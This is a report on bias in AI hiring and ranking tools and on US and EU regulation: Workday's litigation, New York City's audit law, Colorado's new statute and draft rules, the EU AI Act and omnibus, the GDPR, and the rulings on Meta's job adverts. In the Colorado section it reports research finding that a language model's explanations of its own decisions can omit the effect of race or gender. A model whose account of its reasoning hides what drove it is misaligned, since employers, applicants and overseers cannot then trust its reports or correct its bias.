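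Beeler also let Workday keep its bias tests secret. Attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday can therefore tell the public that it tests for bias without showing what it found, but a vendor's statement that it tests its tools is not evidence that they passed. Maatman and colleagues advise other companies to put their lawyers in charge of testing to get the same protection. One argument for the privilege is that companies might test less if plaintiffs could use every bad result against them.

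Workday had to produce reports on the make-up of its workforce because it uses the same tools in its own hiring. Standard reports of this kind count employees by race, sex and type of job, but not by age. They also don't show which applicants the software scored poorly.

Without records, researchers could run a correspondence audit on employers that use a tool. The audit would measure the combined effect of the software and the recruiters. Researchers would need a very large sample and would need to know which employers had the feature switched on. Even with about 83,000 applications, Kline and colleagues couldn't see what happened inside any employer's screening system.

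## What do American laws require of AI hiring tools?

American employers may not discriminate in hiring, with or without software, but few laws require them to test an AI tool for bias before they use it. New York City has required a yearly bias audit since 2023, and the state comptroller found that the city enforced the requirement poorly. Newer state rules mostly entitle applicants to a notice, and some also entitle them to an explanation and a human review. In 2025 the president told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, which leaves most of them to private lawsuits and the states.

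### Federal law and the 2025 order

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Separate federal laws protect people aged 40 and over and people with disabilities. These laws apply whether a manager or a language model screens the applicants, so an employer that turns women away because they are women breaks Title VII in either case.

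The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*. Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* explains that an employer can defend a practice by showing that business necessity justifies its effect. Under Title VII, applicants can still win if the employer refused to adopt an equally useful practice that excluded fewer people.

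On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025). It sets a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". All federal agencies must give low priority to enforcing laws that include it, among them the relevant section of Title VII. The order also gave the attorney general and the chair of the EEOC 45 days to review pending cases that relied on disparate impact.

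The order argues that employers who fear these lawsuits will balance their workforce by race, so the law in effect requires the discrimination it was meant to prevent. This worry has some basis, because the quickest way to raise a low impact ratio is to favour the group with the lower selection rate. But the 1991 amendments forbid employers to adjust test scores or cut-offs by race or sex, and the business-necessity defence lets an employer keep a screen that measures what the job requires.

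An executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue, as the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* are doing, and states can enforce their own laws. But applicants lose the EEOC as an investigator, and it can demand an employer's records before anyone goes to court. The plaintiffs suing Workday couldn't get its customers' applicant data even with a lawsuit under way.

The order doesn't affect disparate treatment, so federal agencies can still act against an employer whose software rejects everyone over 55 or scores Black or female applicants higher because of their names. Many recent chat models slightly favor Black or female applicants in audits, so an employer could face a claim from white or male applicants even if its tool passes the four-fifths rule.

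### New York City's yearly audit

Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use an automated tool to screen people for jobs in New York City. It applies only if the tool produces a score, classification or recommendation that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's narrow definition, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other evidence. If a recruiter gives a model's score the same weight as each of two other criteria, the law doesn't apply, even if she almost always agrees with the model.

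Local Law 144 requires covered employers to have their tools independently audited every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tools, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. If a tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If it scores them, the auditor calculates impact ratios from the share of each group that scored above the overall median. Anzenberg and colleagues used nearly the same rule to compare Match Score with general language models.

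The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, so it can show a penalty for Black men that would not show up in an average over both sexes. It doesn't cover age or disability, although tests of chat models found penalties for older applicants and, in most models, for disabled applicants. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, though a rejected applicant might then cite the figure in a discrimination case.

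The employer must notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool. The notice must list the qualifications or characteristics that the tool will assess and explain how to request an alternative process or an accommodation. The employer doesn't have to offer an alternative process, though disability law may require an accommodation.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of using an unaudited tool counts separately. An employer that used one for 30 days could therefore owe up to

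$500 + (29 × $1,500) = $44,000.

That might worry a small firm, but a large employer would hardly notice it, and either would have to be caught first.

### What an audit of selection rates can miss

Audits under Local Law 144 compare outcomes for real groups of applicants, while a name-swap test measures how a tool's output changes when only the name changes. Their results can differ for the reasons explained earlier, and also because of how the city calculates its ratios.

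One is the mix of jobs. Suppose a tool advances 50% of all applicants for warehouse jobs and 10% of all applicants for office jobs, whatever their group. In group A, 80 people apply for warehouse jobs and 20 for office jobs, while in group B the numbers are reversed. The tool advances

group A: (80 × 50%) + (20 × 10%) = 42 people

group B: (20 × 50%) + (80 × 10%) = 18 people.

The impact ratio is 18 ÷ 42 = 0.43, which looks very bad even though the tool treats the groups alike within each job and a name-swap test would find no bias. The city lets employers rely on audits that combine data from several employers using the same tool, so differences between employers can also distort the ratio or hide a bad result at one of them.

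Using the median as the cut-off can make a tool look fairer than it is in practice. Suppose the two groups are the same size and their scores follow a bell curve, with group B's average a fifth of a standard deviation lower. About 54% of group A and 46% of group B score above the median, so the published ratio is 0.85. But if the employer interviews only the top 5%, it picks about 6% of group A and 4% of group B, and the ratio falls to about two-thirds. Gaebler and colleagues also found the largest gaps at the strictest cut-offs.

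Neither calculation shows why the scores differ. The auditor could test whether names contribute by rerunning the stored applications with the names swapped, but Local Law 144 doesn't require this.

### The comptroller's findings

The New York State Comptroller's office examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. In December 2025 it called the enforcement "ineffective", citing problems in how the department handled complaints and checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

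*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the department checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found 17. Staff also sent only 3 of the auditors' 12 test calls to the right place. The problems concern compliance with the law's audit and notice rules, so they don't show how many of the tools were biased.

Better call handling would fix only part of this. Applicants who never got a notice don't know that software screened them, so they have no reason to complain. An employer that decides its tool falls outside the narrow definition publishes nothing, so outsiders can't distinguish it from an employer that uses no tool.

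DCI Consulting reports that the department promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

### Five sets of rules compared

The table compares Local Law 144 with the main state rules on hiring tools. California appears twice because its civil rights and privacy regulators wrote separate rules.

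| Rules | Date | Who must comply | Main duties | Who can take action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Employers and employment agencies | Yearly audit, published results, notice | The city |
| California, employment regulations | 1 October 2025 | Employers with at least five staff, and their agents | Avoid discriminatory tools, keep records for four years | State civil rights agency, applicants |
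| Illinois, HB 3773 | 1 January 2026 | Nearly all employers | Avoid AI with discriminatory effects, give notice | State human rights agency, applicants |
| California, privacy regulations | 1 January 2027 | Larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data | Notice, access to information, opt-out or human appeal | State privacy agency, attorney general |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Employers of any size, and developers | Notice, explanation, correction of data, human review | Attorney general |

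Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to require notice of AI use in employment decisions and to ban discriminatory uses (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The ban covers AI that has a discriminatory effect, so a claim doesn't require proof that the employer intended to discriminate. The law also specifically forbids employers to use postal codes as a proxy for protected groups. It doesn't require an audit, but an employer that never tests its tool may first learn of a problem from a complaint.

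California's employment regulations give employers a more direct reason to test for bias. In a discrimination case, a court can consider whether the employer tested, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. An employer that wants credit for its testing will probably have to disclose some of it, which discourages the kind of secrecy that protected Workday's tests.

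The first duties under Connecticut's SB 5 took effect on 1 October 2026, and more follow in October 2027. One of the first requires employers to disclose whether mass layoffs involved AI, in the notices that federal law requires before such layoffs, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. These disclosures may show how often AI plays a part in layoffs, but they don't show whether employers chose fairly whom to dismiss.

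### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in May 2024. It would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run risk-management programmes and assess their systems' impact every year, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). After objections from industry and from the governor who had signed it, the state delayed its start date from February to June 2026. The law never took effect, and on 14 May 2026 the governor signed its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

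Commentators disagree about how much of the first law survived. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the change as a refinement, while the law firm Davis Polk lists reasonable care, impact assessments and risk programmes among the things the new law omits. The text of the new law supports Davis Polk, since it contains no duty of reasonable care and doesn't require anyone to test a tool for bias.

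The law requires employers to tell applicants before using a covered tool, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the tool materially influences a decision against an applicant, the employer has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. The applicant can then correct wrong personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores, and can ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

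Developers must tell employers what a tool is for, what kinds of data it was trained on, and what limitations and risks they know of. A developer that has never looked for bias may have little to report. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law asked whether developers should have to disclose their tests and results, or say that they ran none. Such a rule would give employers information that Workday was able to withhold from the people suing it.

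Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Before suing, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This requirement ends in 2030.

The law does more for people who sue over discrimination itself. It confirms that both developers and employers can be liable under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws, and it requires courts to divide the fault between them. A developer is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. Neither can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other. In *Mobley v. Workday*, by contrast, the plaintiffs needed a contested argument about agency to keep Workday, the vendor, in the case.

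The law does not cover some of the tools described earlier. It excludes product recommendations, search, content moderation, and tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review. Nghiem and colleagues' summaries might still be covered because they end with a judgement of how well the applicant suits the job. A purely factual summary would probably be exempt even if it left out more about one group than another, as Gemma's care summaries did for women.

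### Did xAI's lawsuit stop the Colorado law?

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in federal court to block Colorado's 2024 law, and the US Department of Justice intervened. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court issued a temporary restraining order against enforcement on 27 April. LawFuel calls the order an injunction, which can last much longer. Lowenstein Sandler reports that the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, also confirmed that he wouldn't enforce the law that summer.

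Accounts conflict on how xAI's suit affects the new law. Mills wrote in October that enforcement was suspended because of the suit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the new law will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless the suit delays it. But the April order concerned a law that the state has since repealed, and it came more than two weeks before the governor signed the replacement. To stop the new law, xAI would need to challenge it and win a new order. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the date for companies to comply.

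### What would a rejected applicant learn?

Colorado's attorney general has to adopt rules on the explanations and reviews by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Department of Law published the first draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), on 11 August and a revised draft on 6 October.

Under the August draft, an employer would have to give the main reasons for a rejection, and saying that the applicant didn't meet internal standards wouldn't be enough. The employer would also have to disclose any score that was one of the reasons, anything the tool inferred, and the data it used to infer it. The draft's example is a person who loses a job because software used their work history and location as proxies to guess their social class. Applicants today almost never find out about such proxies.

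Under the draft, an employer also breaks the law if it can't accurately explain why the tool influenced the decision. This requirement is hard to meet with a language model. The employer could ask the model to explain its decision, but Karvonen and Marks found that such explanations can leave out the effect of race or gender. A fluent explanation may therefore be wrong, and neither the employer nor the applicant could tell from reading it. An employer would have a better chance of complying if the model scored each job requirement separately and a fixed rule combined the scores, because the employer could then at least identify which requirement kept the applicant from getting an interview.

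The statute requires a human reviewer to have the authority to change the decision, to look at the original evidence and not to default to the tool's output. The August draft adds that the reviewer should, where feasible, be someone who neither made the first decision nor works under the person who did. No automated tool may help with the review. The employer would have 45 days to finish it and would have to record what the reviewer saw and the reasons for the decision.

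These conditions address some of the weaknesses found in experiments on human review, where people mostly followed a biased model. But one of the draft's examples shows that a review could still be shallow. A shop's software refuses someone a credit card, the reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that the credit score was too low, and the draft requires no further review. If employers could do the same, a model that marks every older applicant down by two points would pass, because it would be working as usual. Even a careful reviewer who sees one file at a time would miss a bias of that size, because it shows up only across hundreds of files.

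An employer could also refuse a review that isn't commercially reasonable. The draft puts the burden of proof on the employer and presumes that a review is reasonable when someone has suffered a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. Its examples are about housing, and it doesn't specify whether losing a job interview would qualify. A large employer that rejects thousands of people a week will surely argue that it doesn't.

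### When does a tool influence a decision?

All of these rights depend on whether the tool "materially influences" the decision. The statute requires its output to affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor. In August the Colorado Department of Law proposed two ways to apply this standard. Under the first, a factor is trivial only if its effect was trifling or incidental. Under the second, it can also count as trivial if other, independent factors played a significantly larger role. Both presume that a score mattered if the decision-maker saw it and the decision agreed with it, but employers can present evidence to rebut that presumption.

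According to the US Chamber of Commerce's comments (Crenshaw, 2026), the October draft uses the second version. The Chamber supports that choice but wants the presumption removed. It argues that a trained recruiter who studies a file and happens to agree with the software has decided independently. It also argues that agreement doesn't prove influence, which is true of any single decision.

Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment shows the opposite risk. Participants could read every résumé but still mostly followed the AI, and because the candidates were equally qualified, almost any choice was consistent with the evidence. An employer whose recruiters behaved this way could say that they had reviewed the files, understood the job and had the authority to disagree. Under the second version, the employer might persuade a court that the tool had no material influence, even though the tool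 had determined most of the choices.

The first version lists a better kind of evidence, a judgement the recruiter recorded before seeing the software's output. This distinguishes a recruiter who independently agreed with the software from one who was influenced by it, though it takes the recruiter longer.

California's privacy regulations set a higher threshold than Colorado's, applying only when software substantially replaces human decision-making. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, stressed this difference in July when it asked Colorado to narrow its own rules (CCIA (2026)). Zweifel-Keegan explains that a tool falls outside California's regulations if a person understands its output, reviews it with other relevant information and can change the decision. If a recruiter opens every file and also sees a model's score, the tool is therefore outside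 California's privacy rules but may well be covered in Colorado. California also lets employers skip the opt-out and the human appeal if a tool only assesses ability to do the job and works without unlawful discrimination. An employer can hardly know whether it qualifies for this exception without testing the tool.

### Objections from business and from advocates

The Chamber's most practical complaint is that final rules may appear only shortly before 1 January, and it wants at least 12 months after that before they apply. Weiser's office has said that it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but the Chamber replies that this promise is not binding. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that, at the hearing on 26 October, groups from technology, banking and other industries also complained about the timetable and about conflicts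 with existing laws. The complaint about time is reasonable for the detailed rules but weaker for the basic duties, which employers have been able to read since May and which mostly allow 60 days to correct a mistake.

The Chamber also objects to naming every source of personal data and to disclosing scores, which it says could help people work out how a model operates and cheat it. The scores may be the most valuable part of the disclosure for applicants. If several thousand applicants pooled their scores with their age, race and qualifications, they might find a gap between groups that no single score could reveal. The comparison would be incomplete because only rejected applicants would receive scores, but outsiders currently have almost no data to compare.

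The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other consumer advocacy groups welcomed the draft rules as a step forward but thought them too weak, warning that employers and other deployers could use some provisions to evade responsibility (EPIC summary, 28 October). In a separate comment, *Making review rights usable*, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill argues that before people can challenge a decision, they need its specific grounds and a record of what the reviewer considered (Contestability). The August draft already asks for much of this. Whether these requirements help will depend on how many decisions the final definition of "material influence" excludes.

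### Can Washington override the states?

Executive Order 14281 directed the attorney general to look for grounds on which federal law might override state rules on disparate impact. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported that Trump signed a second order in December 2025, aimed at state AI laws in general. That order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

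Neither order cancels a state law. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) criticised headlines that suggested otherwise. Congress can override a state law by statute, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The orders matter because they bring the federal government into those court cases, as when the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado.

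In June 2026, House members from both parties proposed a framework that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reports that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law by 26 October. The effect of any such law on applicants would depend on its wording. If it overrode only rules written for AI, it could end Colorado's notices and New York's audits but leave ordinary discrimination law in place, along with the claims against Workday.

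## What do European rules require of hiring tools, feeds and generated text?

The EU's AI Act will require vendors to check recruitment software for bias from 2 December 2027. Until then, people disadvantaged by a biased hiring tool have to rely on older equality and data-protection law. The largest platforms already have to assess whether their feeds discriminate. The rules on generated text mostly concern labelling.

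| Rules | What they cover here | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Equality law | Hiring, job adverts, services | Now |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Decisions made solely by software | Since May 2018 |
| Digital Services Act | Feeds on very large platforms | Since August 2023 for the first platforms |
| AI Act, banned practices | Emotion recognition at work | Since 2 February 2025 |
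| AI Act, transparency | Chatbots and generated text | Since 2 August 2026, with four extra months for older systems to mark their output |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Recruitment tools | From 2 December 2027 |

### What the AI Act asks of recruitment tools

The European Commission's online guide to the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, covers AI intended for recruiting or selecting people, including tools that target job adverts, filter applications or evaluate candidates. A tool can be exempt if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people, for example by predicting how well they would do a job. A model that scores applicants is therefore high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice.

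The vendor, which the Act calls the provider, must identify and reduce the risks its tool poses to people's rights. It must use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for and take steps to prevent biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. It must also document the system, build in automatic logging and tell employers how accurate the tool is. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that these duties also cover vendors outside the EU that sell there.

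The Act sets no minimum impact ratio and doesn't prescribe a particular bias test. Vendors of hiring tools assess their own compliance, because among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. New York City, by contrast, requires an independent audit.

The data rules are harder to apply to language models. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system developed without training a model must meet them only for its test data. But many hiring tools will consist of a prompt and a model that someone else trained. It isn't clear whether the vendor of such a tool must examine the original training data, which it has probably never seen, or only test the finished tool properly.

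An employer must follow the vendor's instructions, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Most private employers don't have to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. That duty falls mainly on public bodies and private companies that provide public services.

An employer that uses a general chatbot to screen applicants may take on the provider's duties under the Act, because these pass to anyone who turns a general system into a high-risk one. The original developer must then provide documentation and technical access and disclose known weaknesses, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not make this change. A small firm that pastes CVs into a chatbot with such a restriction could therefore owe all the provider's duties and have no right to the developer's help.

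### Human oversight and explanations

Vendors must design high-risk tools so that people can oversee them, and employers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Those people must be able to understand the tool's limits, override its output and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. Awareness may not prevent over-reliance, since in Wilson and colleagues' experiment even participants who thought poorly of the AI's recommendations shifted towards them.

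Under Article 86, a rejected applicant will be able to ask the employer what part the tool played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies when the decision significantly affects the applicant and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. As in Colorado, an employer can describe a language model's role much more easily than it can explain what actually led to the model's output.

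### Why the duties start in December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them by 16 months for everything in Annex III, including recruitment. It cites late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities, which would have made compliance more expensive than expected.

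The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

Many tools may remain exempt from the high-risk rules after 2027. If a vendor puts a tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly, and the vendor can keep selling new copies of the unchanged product. However, tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

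This gives vendors a reason to keep an old model, because replacing it with a newer, less biased one might count as a significant change and make every duty apply at once. The omnibus doesn't specify whether putting a new language model behind the same interface counts as a change of design, although doing so can considerably alter the gaps between groups.

The omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not the right to an explanation in Article 86, which formally began to apply in August 2026. Since the right covers only high-risk systems, applicants probably can't use it until the classification rules apply, and even then perhaps not against an older, unchanged tool.

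The EU already bans employers from using AI to infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines extend the ban to job candidates. A video-interview tool that scores enthusiasm from someone's face or voice could therefore break the law.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

To calculate an impact ratio by race or disability, a company has to know applicants' race or disability. European law treats both as special categories of data, which organisations generally may not process without a specific legal ground. Sex and age aren't special categories, so checks for those are simpler.

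Article 4a, which the omnibus added to the AI Act, lets companies use special-category data to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. A company must restrict access to the data, record why it needed them, keep other parties from seeing them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The permission already applies, so vendors can use it to prepare for 2027. It also covers employers and providers of systems that aren't high-risk, but doesn't oblige either group to look for bias.

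The National Law Review reports that the EU's data-protection authorities wanted this kind of processing to remain limited to what is strictly necessary and subject to strong safeguards. Their caution makes sense because a file of applicants' ethnicities could do a lot of damage if it were leaked or misused. But the conditions affect which audits a company can run, since it would have to explain why a name-swap test, which needs no sensitive data, isn't enough. It could answer that such a test misses proxies.

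The ban on access by other parties is the hardest condition to reconcile with a good audit. Read literally, it could stop an employer from sending applicants' self-reported ethnicity to an outside auditor or to the vendor whose model the employer wants to check. Early deletion also makes it harder to combine data from several months.

### Data-protection limits on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example. The right has exceptions for contracts, specific laws and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

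Article 22 may still apply when a recruiter approves every rejection. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a hiring score that recruiters nearly always follow. The case concerned loans, though, and a rejected applicant would need evidence of how closely the recruiters followed the score.

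The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. Its data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published the results of its audits of AI recruitment tools in November 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed gender and ethnicity from names instead of asking, and some collected far more data than they needed. The regulator made almost 300 recommendations, which the companies accepted in full or in part.

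The guessed characteristics are a problem even when a vendor uses them only to check for bias, because wrong labels can hide a gap between groups. The regulator examined how companies handled data and didn't compare selection rates, so its audits show poor practices but not how much any tool favoured one group.

In June 2025 the regulator followed up with a strategy that prioritised further scrutiny of automated decisions in recruitment. That same month, Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act, which relaxes the limits on solely automated decisions unless they involve special-category data. Applicants keep the right to human intervention, so British rules now rely more on people noticing and challenging automated decisions than on preventing them.

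### What large platforms must do about feeds

The main rules for social media feeds come from the Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission's list of such platforms includes X, LinkedIn and Facebook. Recommender systems for social media aren't on the AI Act's high-risk list.

Every online platform must explain the main criteria its recommender uses and why they matter. The largest platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Facebook and Instagram had a chronological feed, but it was hard to find and the apps switched back to the profiled feed when users reopened them.

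In October 2025, in preliminary proceedings, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta, which owns both apps, to make the option easy to reach and to keep it on once a user has chosen it (DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025)). According to an official Dutch summary published by Officiële bekendmakingen, the deadline was 31 December 2025, and the court considered the automatic switch a forbidden "dark pattern", meaning a design that steers people away from their own choice.

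A feed without profiling can still be unfair to the people who post. A chronological feed avoids bias from a ranking model, but a platform might also meet the rule with a language model that ranks posts by their text, in the same order for every reader. Pagan and colleagues tested roughly this kind of ranking, and older authors gained visibility while Black authors lost it.

The duty to assess systemic risks is more useful here. At least once a year, the largest platforms must examine how their services, including their recommenders, could harm fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. But the law doesn't require them to publish reach by gender or race, so a platform could discuss discrimination at length without giving the figure that would settle a complaint like the one LinkedIn faced. Approved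 researchers can, however, ask the largest platforms for internal data to study these risks.

If a platform builds an AI system into its service, both laws can apply. The European Union uses the platform's risk assessment and audit as the starting point for checking such a system. It puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of enforcing the AI Act. This arrangement avoids two separate investigations, but a weak risk assessment could limit the checks under both laws.

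### Facebook's job adverts

The clearest European findings of gender bias on a platform concern the software that decides who sees an advert. This software isn't a language model, so the findings aren't evidence of how language models rank posts or applicants, but they show how equality law can apply to a ranking system.

In 2022 and 2023, the campaign group Global Witness placed real job adverts on Facebook in several countries. Men made up 90.9% of those shown adverts for stereotypically male jobs such as mechanic, and women 78.6% for stereotypically female jobs such as preschool teacher, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. If equal numbers of men and women could have seen each advert, the disadvantaged group's exposure relative to the other's was

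9.1 ÷ 90.9 = 0.10 for the male jobs

21.4 ÷ 78.6 = 0.27 for the female jobs.

These gaps are far larger than those in most name-swap tests of hiring models, but they measure who sees a job advert rather than who is selected. People can't apply for a job they don't know about, though some who never saw the advert wouldn't have applied anyway.

Meta told CNN in 2023 that it didn't allow advertisers to target job adverts by gender. Adverts can still be shown mostly to one gender, because the delivery software learns from what users click. If fewer women click on adverts for mechanic jobs, the software can learn to show women fewer of them, including women who would have been interested.

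The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Meta Ireland had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing job ads on Facebook. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, experiments created a presumption of discrimination that Meta failed to rebut. The institute held that Meta had a duty to monitor its software for stereotyping and neutralise it. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that Meta had acknowledged the software could use gender as an input. The ruling isn't legally binding, but a court would have to consider it.

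France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025. It recommended that Meta make its job adverts non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report what it had done, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*. Meta disagreed and said it was considering its options.

The AI Act may also cover job adverts from 2027, since Annex III includes AI intended to place targeted job adverts. Meta could argue that its software delivers adverts of every kind and isn't intended for recruitment, or that the software was on the market before the deadline.

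### Why labels don't deal with stereotypes

The AI Act's rules on generated text are about its origin. Companies that offer text generators must, where technically feasible, mark the output in a form that software can detect. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt. The requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and the omnibus gave those already on the market until 2 December. Chatbots must also make clear that users are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

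People who publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless someone has reviewed the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. The rule doesn't apply to a chatbot-written reference letter that a head teacher signs, because the head teacher isn't publishing it to inform the public.

Even perfect labelling of AI-written text wouldn't help a woman whose reference letter calls her "warm" instead of "capable", because the reader still wouldn't know that the model would have described a man differently. Some generated text does fall under stricter rules because of how it is used. A summary that judges how well an applicant suits a job seems to be part of a recruitment tool. Recruitment tools are on the high-risk list, and so is software that assesses eligibility for public care.

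Otherwise, stereotyped wording is mostly a matter for general equality law. In training slides on AI and discrimination, Luetz (2026) points to the EU's 2006 directive on equal treatment of men and women at work, including its articles on banned discrimination and the burden of proof. If a woman loses a job because of a biased letter or summary, she may have a claim under the national law that implements the directive. A model that makes every doctor in its stories male usually gives rise to no claim, because no identifiable person has lost a job or a service.

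### Prior duties or liability after harm?

Equality law holds people responsible after discrimination has happened. In *Recruiter of computer?*, the Dutch human rights institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) tells employers that they are responsible if an algorithm discriminates, even by accident.

The best argument for relying on liability is that it already covers all three uses and doesn't depend on predicting how a system will fail. The Dutch institute ruled against Meta without a special AI law, based on how the software behaved. A fixed test in a technical standard could examine the wrong thing, since the same model can favour different groups when it scores, ranks or sets salaries. Duties that apply before any harm occurs also cost money even when a tool is harmless. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Act for demanding too much of high-risk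 systems and calls the omnibus more cosmetic than real.

But liability works only if somebody finds the harm, and a rejected applicant sees only their own result. Once European claimants establish facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to show that there was none. This rule helped in the Facebook case, but the facts are often difficult to get. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whom the employer had hired, although a court could take the employer's silence into account.

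Global Witness could get its evidence by buying adverts, but nobody can get an employer's applicant records that way. This is the best argument for duties that apply before any harm occurs. A vendor that must test its tool and keep records can fix a bias before it affects anyone, and if it doesn't, the records can support a claim. The European Commission similarly argues that existing law is insufficient because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision.

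The EU has done less to make claims easier. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability directive that would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems. New product-liability rules that cover software apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, but they don't compensate for a lost job, as they do for injury, property damage and data loss.

The record-keeping and testing duties therefore seem the most important to keep, even if legislators cut other paperwork. The omnibus lets national bodies that enforce equality law obtain a tool's documentation through the market regulator, which must request it from the vendor or employer if necessary. This could give an equality body the kind of evidence that the plaintiffs suing Workday have struggled to get. But for most recruitment tools, vendors won't have to produce that documentation before December 2027.
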